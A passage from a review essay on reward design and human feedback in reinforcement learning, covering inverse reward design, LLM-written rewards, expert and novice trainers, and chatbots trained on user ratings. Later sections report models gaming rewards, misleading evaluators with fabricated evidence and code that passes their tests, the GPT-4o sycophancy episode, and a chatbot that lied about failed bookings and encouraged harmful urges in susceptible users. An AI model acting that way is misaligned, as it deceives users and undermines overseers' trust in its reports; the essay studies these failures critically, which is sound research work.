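A designer may keep the crash penalty small on purpose, because a large one can teach a beginner agent, which crashes constantly, never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start with a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its proper value as the agent improves. The papers also described research in simulators, including one racing game, rather than on public roads. But a small penalty chosen to help learning is still the wrong definition of good driving, and none of the eight closely examined papers that rewarded methods explained which part of the reward was the real goal and which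 was a learning aid. None of them discussed potential-based shaping, which is designed to keep the two safely separate, or any similar guarantee.

Trial and error lets designers fix failures that show up in training. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no catastrophic loopholes because the designers had already seen agents exploit them and patched the reward function. But a reward function that tolerates too many crashes may look fine until the agent becomes good enough for that tolerance to matter.

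### Treating a written reward as evidence

If experts' reward functions are unreliable, an agent could take them less literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environments she had in mind when she wrote it.

Suppose a designer is creating a robot for a place with grass and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and penalises it for walking on grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function gives it a weight of 0, and a robot that follows the function literally will walk straight through lava. But the training environment has no lava, so a function with a large penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. She had no reason to choose one function over the other, so we can infer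 her preferences from the grass penalty, which changed the robot's route, but not from the 0 for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a model of the designer. If her true goal is $w^*$ and the training environment is $\tilde{M}$, the probability that she writes the function $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto e^{\beta\, V(\tilde{w})}$$

where $V(\tilde{w})$ is how much the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces in training is worth under her true goal, and β is how good she is at designing rewards. With β = 1, she is about 20 times as likely to write a function whose behaviour is worth 3 more to her. The agent then works backwards with Bayes' rule, from the function she wrote to the goals that could have led her to write it.

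The agent must then act without knowing which of many possible goals is correct. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, and the agent can take a four-step shortcut over one lava square or an eight-step detour. It assigns equal probability to a lava penalty of 0 and a lava penalty of 6. The shortcut is worth −4 or −10, for an average of −7, and the detour is worth −8, so an agent that maximises the average walks through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent judge each option by its worst case among the goals it considers plausible, which makes the detour better. They acknowledge that the same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

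"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated grids with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, including when lava had no label and appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern among 50 sensor readings. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ. Both robots did much worse when software first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because the software sometimes classified lava as the target.

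No people designed rewards in these tests. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the agent can measure, and that the designer's errors are random. Booth and colleagues note that the Hungry Thirsty results support the basic idea, because many functions worked in some layouts and not in others. If P25 was thinking of the layout with food three steps away, the agent could infer from the resulting behaviour that P25 wanted it to eat, but with the nine-step layout in mind, the agent would take endless drinking as evidence of what P25 wanted. Five of the 30 participants wrote functions that were invalid even in the easy layouts, and most made the same kind of mistake, which a model of random errors doesn't capture.

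*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by having the designer write a separate reward function for each environment, then treating them all as evidence of one goal. This reduced the burden on designers and improved the agents' performance. The designer no longer has to find one set of numbers that works everywhere, a requirement that most of the invalid Hungry Thirsty functions failed to meet. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the designer knows her true reward function "implicitly" and approximately succeeds in picking a function that serves it in training.

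### Scoring a reward function against preferences

Another approach is to catch the errors before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, picture a division of labour in which someone who knows the task ranks examples of behaviour and a reinforcement-learning practitioner writes the reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two agree, using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, it is

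$$\frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

In their driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above a parked car under this reward, whereas most people would rather leave it parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because the score counts every pair equally, the designer can't tell from it that the one disagreement is dangerous.

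Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 runs of Hungry Thirsty and asked them to choose the better of two reward functions. With only the ranking, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the ranking, and 95% when they saw a chart of the disagreements as well. The improvement is large, but the ranking came from the task's own measure, so it contained no human error, and the practitioners only had to choose a reward function rather than write one.

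In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners set the weights themselves. All had a master's degree or a PhD and used reinforcement learning in their work. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward has eight weighted terms. Participants could watch 15 pairs of clips, see which clip in each pair a "domain expert" (one of the researchers) preferred, and check the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the alignment score.

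Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the score and 20% for the five people without it. The standard error on the 20% was 20 percentage points, which for five people means that one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. These experts were much better qualified than the students who played Hungry Thirsty, and they were given the right eight terms. But the groups were tiny, and the difference between them was barely statistically significant.

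Even with the score, participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it. Muslimani and colleagues, who had set out to help experts write rewards by hand, concluded that software should do the tuning. They turned the score into an objective for training a reward model on a person's comparisons, the kind of feedback non-expert trainers are meant to give. In four simulated tasks, including the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the resulting models matched or outperformed ones fitted with the usual Bradley–Terry method.

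### Rewards written by language models

People who can't program can now ask a language model for a reward function. If the model wrote good ones, the gap between experts and novices would matter much less. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three influential systems. L2R first drafts a template for the reward, while Text2Reward and Eureka write the code directly. Eureka also searches through many candidates and has the model improve them. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes such systems for often needing human feedback or extensive search. In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025), the model only adjusts the weights of reward terms that someone still has to choose for each game. It adjusts them in response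 to a request, such as to drive as fast as possible without leaving the track.

Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward function that a language model wrote for a grid game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model added a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth up to 0.02/0.01 = 2, more than the one-off goal reward of 1. Human trainers create the same kind of loop, called a positive circuit, with praise.

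Wang and colleagues reduced such failures by training an agent briefly, checking whether it earned a lot of reward without succeeding, and asking the model to revise the reward function. The table shows agents' success rates on two of the researchers' grid games when the reward functions were written by Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and by the stronger Opus 5. Opus 5 also received fuller instructions, including a list of common mistakes.

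| Reward function | Key and door | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by hand | 100% | 29.2% |
| Haiku 4.5, first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Haiku 4.5, revised | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Opus 5, first attempt | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| Opus 5, revised | 99.9% | 99.9% |

In the corridor game, the language models did far better than the human designers. Much of the improvement came from telling the models what usually goes wrong. When the first attempt already used the fuller instructions, revision brought no statistically reliable further gain for any model. Extra rewards didn't always help. In a game about avoiding lava, agents with only the task's own reward did best, at 64%. The method also relies on a programmed test of success, which these games include but a user's new goal usually lacks.

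In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked Gemini 3, a Google model, to write reward functions for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic from a description alone. They then compared how these functions ranked 500 runs with how the intended reward ranked them. For the simplest goal, maximising the average speed of traffic, a very detailed description produced perfect agreement (a score of 1.00). For minimising health risks in the insulin task, a very detailed description scored only 0.21, hardly better than the 0.16 scored with no description of the goal.

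The same model did much better when it compared outcomes. In EARS, the method Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, language models first jointly select a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown. The software then generates pairs of outcomes, and a model given the description picks the better one. Weights fitted to these choices raised the agreement in the insulin task from 0.21 to 0.84. EARS also did better in most of the other tests, though not with a realistic description of the goal of balancing traffic speed against safe distances. Even for a language model, comparing outcomes is often easier than writing down the trade-off. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't train agents on the resulting reward functions, and a language model with access to the intended reward wrote all the descriptions.

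Style of movement is especially hard to describe in code. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that is told to trot but earns a high reward by pulling itself along on its front legs while its hind legs drag. The ROOT system adds a model that watches videos of the trained robot and explains what looks wrong. Another model uses these comments to revise the reward, and it can return to any earlier version if a change makes things worse. Across seven tasks, a video model gave the behaviour an average score of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, compared with 3.56 for the best earlier system. On a sideways "crab crawl", the robot's footwork was correct 48% of the time with ROOT, compared with 2% with Eureka and 65% with Text2Reward.

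Human judges favoured ROOT less strongly than the video model did. They preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other systems, and 51% is close to chance. The video model's ratings may also overstate ROOT's performance, because ROOT uses the same kind of judge to guide its search.

The researchers in these studies wrote or generated the descriptions themselves. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), members of the public watched videos of a rescue robot or a kitchen robot and judged whether it followed a specification they were given. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list as an open question what kinds of description people can provide. A user who wouldn't think to mention lava to a programmer may not mention it to a language model either.

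## Comparisons of expert and non-expert trainers

Experts who write poor reward functions may still be good at judging behaviour, so they could be better trainers than novices. Taylor lists five groups who might contribute to a reinforcement-learning project, from machine-learning specialists to laypeople, and judges that all five can help while the agent learns, but he offers no measurements. Most existing comparisons fall well short of a fair test, which would give experts and novices the same task, instructions and time, and include enough people in each group that one unusual trainer couldn't decide the result.

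### Recognising success

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. The researchers recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots they would train. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad to train one agent, and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips to train another. One of the researchers, acting as the "expert", also trained Cheetah and Swimmer. With both kinds of feedback, the expert's agents did better than the novices' average.

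The expert trained only one agent per robot with each kind of feedback, and a single agent from a trainer no better than the novices would still beat the novices' average about half the time. On Cheetah the chance was higher, because one novice's ratings produced an agent with a final score below −10, while most of the other novices' agents scored above 20. If six agents score 20 and a seventh scores −10, the average is about 16, and all six beat it. White and colleagues suspect that the people who did very badly on Cheetah had misunderstood the task.

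It is also unclear which kind of expertise helped. White and colleagues present the comparison as a test of task knowledge, but a researcher on the project also knows how the algorithm uses ratings and has probably watched many agents learn.

The Hopper result is more informative, even though it involved no expert. Christiano and colleagues gave all the feedback for their backflip themselves, which left open whether anyone else could teach it. White and colleagues report that the best agents their novices trained learned the backflip, both from ratings and from comparisons. The novices had first watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour, and the paper doesn't say how many of the six succeeded. Still, people with no knowledge of the robot or the algorithm can apparently teach a movement that is hard to specify in code, as long as they can see when it is going well.

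The novices gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, and found rating less demanding. This goes against the common view that comparisons are easier, though the novices only had to choose between "good" and "bad", which is about as simple as a rating can be.

### Letting novices guide exploration

If novices can recognise progress but sometimes get it wrong, an algorithm could use their feedback in a way that makes errors less costly. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, do this with a system called HuGE. It shows people two situations that the robot has reached and asks which is closer to the goal. From the answers it estimates each situation's distance from the goal, $d$, and uses the estimates only to decide where the robot should explore next. It picks situation $s$ as a starting point with probability

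$$P(s) \propto e^{-\alpha\, d(s)}$$

where α sets how far the robot trusts the crowd. Suppose the robot has reached two places, with estimated distances of 1 and 3. With α = 1, it explores from the nearer one 88% of the time. If the crowd has the order backwards, the robot still explores from the better place 12% of the time, so it will get there eventually. With α = 0.1 the split is 55 to 45, which is safer if the crowd is wrong and slower if it is right.

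The robot learns its policy separately, by treating whatever it reached as if that had been the goal. If it tries to open a cabinet and opens the microwave instead, the software stores the attempt as a correct example of opening a microwave. The robot never adds up people's feedback, so a positive circuit cannot form. In an ordinary system, Torne told MIT News in *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, the agent would "take the reward function too seriously".

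In their main test with people, Torne and colleagues recruited 109 non-experts in 13 countries, who gave about 25 answers each on average. The robot, in a simulated kitchen, learned better from their 2,678 answers than from a program's answers based on a simple reward function or from 1,670 answers by four people. The crowd gave 60% more answers than the four people, so the second comparison doesn't show that a varied crowd beats a small group. The study shows that a crowd of novices is good enough for this method, but not whether experts would be better, because no group of experts took part.

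HuGE also works only for tasks defined by reaching a final state. It doesn't suit patrolling, which has no final state, or trotting, because a robot could reach the same place by dragging its legs.

### Fifty untrained trainers

Novices also differ from each other. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm or the tasks. Each watched an agent learn to bowl, search a maze for treasure and chase an opponent through a maze, and scored its behaviour continuously by hovering a mouse over a scale.

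The software added people's scores to the game's own reward, so GUIDE doesn't test whether people can replace a reward function. The game's reward also protected the trainers from the common mistake of praising an agent so much that it walks in circles to collect praise. The game subtracted 1 point for each step in the maze, and Ji and Chen, who later reused the data, give the range of the human scores as −1 to 1. If the two simply add up, constant praise only cancels this penalty, and the agent earns nothing by walking in circles.

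In both maze games, the average agent did much better than one trained without human feedback, and its success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than with an updated version of Deep TAMER. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

Before the training, everyone took six short cognitive tests. The 15 people with the best scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. Two tests of spatial reasoning, which involved rotating shapes mentally and fitting them together, were the strongest predictors of how well a person's agents performed. People with faster reflexes got better results in the chasing game. In the maze games, the software assumed a one-second feedback delay for everybody, so it may have credited slower people's feedback to the wrong actions and caused part of their disadvantage.

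The tests don't measure expertise in the task, in reinforcement learning or in teaching agents. The results show that non-experts vary considerably in ability, and a study with seven novices is too small to average out these differences. The links between individual tests and individual games are less certain, because six tests and three games make 18 pairs, and about one would look significant by chance.

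*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) varied the quality of the experts who advised several learning algorithms on one-step decisions. Better experts did not consistently improve the results, and the effect of expert quality depended on the algorithm.

### Pooling votes

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used the recordings from those 50 people to study how the agent keeps learning from a reward model after the trainer leaves. They noticed that trainers scored similar behaviour very differently at different times, and suggest that people reward exploration early on and expect results later. Kharyal and colleagues saw a related problem between people. Their eight raters spread their ratings over the scale in very different ways.

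Ji and Chen compared scores only within five-second windows. Each window holds ten clips, which make 45 pairs. They counted a pair as tied if its scores differed by less than 5% of the range. Reward models fitted to these comparisons beat GUIDE's in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people with the best test scores. When the feedback came from all 50 people, the models did slightly worse than GUIDE's in the treasure game.

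The second step was to combine the trainers' feedback by voting. The software fits a separate reward model to each person's feedback and uses all 50 models to compare two clips. If 35 models score the first clip higher, the pair gets a label of roughly 0.7, and a new reward model learns from these labels. Agents trained this way did well in both groups. In the two maze games, they even beat agents trained with a detailed, expert-written reward function based on distance to the target and the area explored. Zhang and colleagues had treated that function as an approximate upper limit.

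This is the best evidence that novices' feedback can compete with an expert's reward function, but the comparison was uneven. For each game, fifty people gave ten minutes of feedback each, more than eight hours in total, and their feedback was compared with a single handwritten function. Experts' functions are often flawed, and Ji and Chen don't say how much effort went into this one. The agents also still benefited from the game's own reward during the live training. Bowling had no expert function to compare with.

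With voting, the results for the best 15 and for all 50 were similar. This is weak evidence that voting makes individual ability matter less, because all 50 models seem to have voted in both cases, which would mean the two groups' agents learned from much the same labels. The 15 best scorers made up 30% of the voters and cast 30% to 31% of the winning votes, so they sided with the majority hardly more often than the others.

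Mixing everyone's feedback into one reward model worked well in bowling, but voting worked better in the maze games. Voting suits these games because all the trainers wanted the same thing. When people want different things, as with the students who need the Pell Grant, a vote can override the minority.

### Labellers and researchers

A written answer is harder to judge than a backflip, so researchers who train language models have often checked how closely hired labellers agree with them. The "expert" in these comparisons is usually the person who wrote the labelling instructions. Agreement therefore shows that labellers apply the researchers' standard, but both labellers and researchers could still be wrong.

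Early results showed low agreement between researchers and labellers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a researcher and a labeller chose the same summary only 38% of the time, though they were choosing from several. Later studies mostly had people choose between two options. These were summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), answers to users' requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and chatbot replies in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *HREF* (2024) recruited annotators with university degrees and a strong record, and kept 16 of the 50 who took its qualification test.

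| Source | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers and researchers | 77% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers among themselves | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened labellers among themselves | 72.6% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Unscreened labellers among themselves | 77.3% |
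| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers and researchers | About 63% |
| *HREF* | Degree-holding annotators among themselves | 67% |

The tasks differ, so small differences between studies mean little. The 77% in the first row is also partly due to selection. The researchers trained the labellers, explained their own preferences between summaries, and kept the labellers who agreed with them often enough.

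Researchers disagree with each other, which limits what comparing labellers with them can show. If every pair has a right answer and errors are independent, researchers who agree with each other 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time. Even a labeller who never made a mistake would agree with a researcher only about 84% of the time. After discussing a pair, researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Many of their disagreements were therefore probably oversights, although some people may just have deferred to the others.

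Pooling helped here too, as taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model.

The crowdworkers in the 63% row had much less guidance. The researchers selected them mainly for the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" meant. The reward model fitted to their choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers themselves did, perhaps because individual slips cancelled out. Mistakes that many crowdworkers share don't cancel out in this way. For example, crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, even though they could have checked the links by clicking them. The reward model also scored a fluent but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't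 know".

How researchers ask for feedback can matter as much as whom they ask. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall judgement. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

### Answers trained to win approval

All these figures describe people judging answers from a given model, but training changes the answers and may make them harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,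 and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models. One was based on the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on users' votes on a public chatbot-comparison site. They had too little human feedback for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer and how often they were wrong overall.

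| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judges | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, users' votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. They earned more for correct judgements, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness does not explain the results.

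The trained reading model produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

Familiarity with this kind of task did not keep these evaluators from being fooled. However, Wen and colleagues didn't vary skill or time, and specialists with an hour might have done much better. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Knowing how the model was trained may not help much either, since Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few answers can be fooled in the same way. The models were also small, at about seven billion parameters,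 so the figures may not apply to current systems.

Rewarding true correctness instead of people's approval made the models more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. But this requires known correct answers, and human feedback is most useful where there are none. HuGE avoids the problem by never making people's approval the target, which works because software can check whether the robot has reached its goal.

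Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. Other proposals would help the evaluator directly, by splitting the task into parts, having a model write criticisms or test cases, or letting two models debate. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors, which evaluators most need help with.

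## Large systems trained on users' feedback

Users of a public system choose their own goals, come and go as they like, and mostly give no feedback, whereas trainers in a laboratory usually teach a goal that somebody else chose and stay until the session ends. Cobot, a software character in the online community LambdaMOO, is an early and well-documented example of a system trained by such users.

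### Cobot's five months of training

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, raising a topic or starting a "roll call", a game in which people announce that they agree with a phrase from the recent conversation. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 of these actions, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot*. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. One person, "User M", responded to 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received feedback.

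For most users, Cobot learned almost no preference among the nine actions. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time, which closely matched M's rewards. User S gave feedback on only 69 actions, but this raised the probability of remarks such as "It sure is quiet" from 11% to 38%. Cobot kept a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room, so that M's tastes wouldn't dominate when M was away.

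Ordinary users can therefore teach an agent what they like if they have a clear preference and make the effort to express it, but few did. However, Isbell and colleagues compared Cobot's policy with the rewards M gave, not with a separate account of what M wanted. M may have rewarded roll calls out of love for them, or may have enjoyed seeing Cobot respond to training.

The average reward fell over the five months, even from M and S, whose preferences Cobot had learned. A developer who judged the training by average reward would therefore have concluded that it failed. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people grew bored with Cobot's actions, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding it. The study had no control version of Cobot that ignored feedback, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed.

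Cobot also changed how its trainers behaved. Before it learned from rewards, it began reporting statistics on who interacted with whom, and the number of events directed at it rose from about 3 to more than 50 out of every 1,000 in its usual room (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). Users competed for a higher place on its list of favourite playmates, and one boasted of having worked hard to overtake another. Others complained about the noise. People who are trying to improve a statistic may give feedback for reasons that have little to do with the agent's behaviour.

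### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The other signals covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave. The company had to decide how much weight to give each signal.

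OpenAI established that the update used the ratings and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the ratings caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have tested its suspicion by training the same update without the ratings, but it did not report doing so.

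Several checks failed to detect the problem. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one and served as a control group. But the test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to please its raters would do well. A control group can show that users prefer a new model, but not that their preference is a good measure of what helps them.

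Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users in the test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. A few experienced people had noticed something that the users' ratings had not shown. This is weak evidence that experts are generally better judges, because the warning was vague and some testers were more concerned about tone than about sycophancy.

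OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, because someone who receives bad advice may rate it highly within seconds and discover the harm months later.

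### A controlled test of heart reactions

Meta tested a similar reward signal in a way that makes cause and effect much clearer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that the trained annotators who usually compare a chatbot's answers may not share its users' priorities. They therefore trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, as they did for about one in 1,000.

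Han and colleagues combined the reward model for hearts with two others. One predicted which answers annotators would find more helpful, and the other penalised unsafe answers. The safety model was needed partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Three versions of the chatbot had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and differed only in the weight for hearts. The researchers then assigned users to the versions at random.

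| Weight for hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only the weight differed, so the extra training on hearts must have caused the increase, unless it was due to chance. The effect was small in absolute terms, since a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is less certain. It was only moderately significant, and the calculation may overstate its significance by treating every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

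People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Users didn't need to misjudge anything for the model to learn to produce farewells, because the reward model credited the farewell with a heart sincerely given for the conversation. In one example, the version with the highest weight repeatedly answered a user's gibberish with a goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

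Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers given a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The analysis was observational, with no control group. It adjusted for a few differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent, but friendly people, or people who already liked the chatbot, might both give more hearts and stay longer. Such a correlation can help researchers choose which signals to test, but it can't show that training a chatbot to collect hearts will make people stay, and a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye might drive them away.

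### Users who reward harmful answers

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for harmful ways that a chatbot might learn to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained for safety, and used language models to play the users. They repeatedly trained the chatbot to give more of the answers that earned a thumbs-up and fewer of those that earned a thumbs-down.

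In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users discussed an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training.

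Not every user would realistically reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The chatbot then behaved well with most users and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the susceptible ones. Suppose ordinary users give responsible advice +1 and encouragement −1, while susceptible users do the opposite. A chatbot that always gives responsible advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while one that gives each group the response it rewards averages 1. The overall gain is only 0.04, but the difference in each conversation with a susceptible user is 2, so training strongly reinforces treating that user differently.

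Cobot adapted to User M in much the same way, but by design. Personalisation lets users get what they want, but it also lets a system learn which users will approve of bad advice. Paid annotators offer some protection because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Wen and colleagues found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

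Safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Even when standard safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they didn't prevent the harmful behaviour in the conversations about urges. They did improve the chatbot's scores on some safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but discouraged people from travelling, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected little wrong with a chatbot that misbehaved with only 2% of users.

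The researchers used only simulated users and instructed them to reward harmful answers, so the study can't show how many real users would do so, or whether a current commercial model with stronger safeguards would learn to exploit them. It does show that a model can learn to exploit such users even when they are a small minority, and that an average rating across all users would hardly reveal the problem.

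### Learning from what users write next

Users often reveal in their next message what was good about an answer, which a thumbs-up doesn't show. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of chatbot conversations. In the later parts of conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, whereas trainers in laboratory studies mostly give praise. Users trying to get a task done have a reason to point out mistakes but little reason to thank the chatbot.

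The praise was also an unreliable guide to what the model should learn. In one collection of feedback, some users tried to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. These users knew what they wanted and conveyed it clearly, but they were praising behavior that nobody else should want the model to learn.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, to rewrite answers that users had complained about, once from the original request alone and once from the request and the complaint together. They then trained small models on one set of rewrites or the other. With data from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations, using the complaints raised Vicuna-7B's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on a test of longer, more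 complex requests from 28.0 to 23.4.

One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that the harder requests were already clear, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes followed them less closely. Some of the noise in the feedback data also came from the software that searched for feedback, rather than from the users. In conversations that the researchers had fully labelled by hand, the software found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

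Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users' feedback helps models improve their answers but that automated judges fail to recognise the improvement. They had models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the rate at which a large model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and the rate for a small model from 26% to 53%. When only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem, a judging model chose that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

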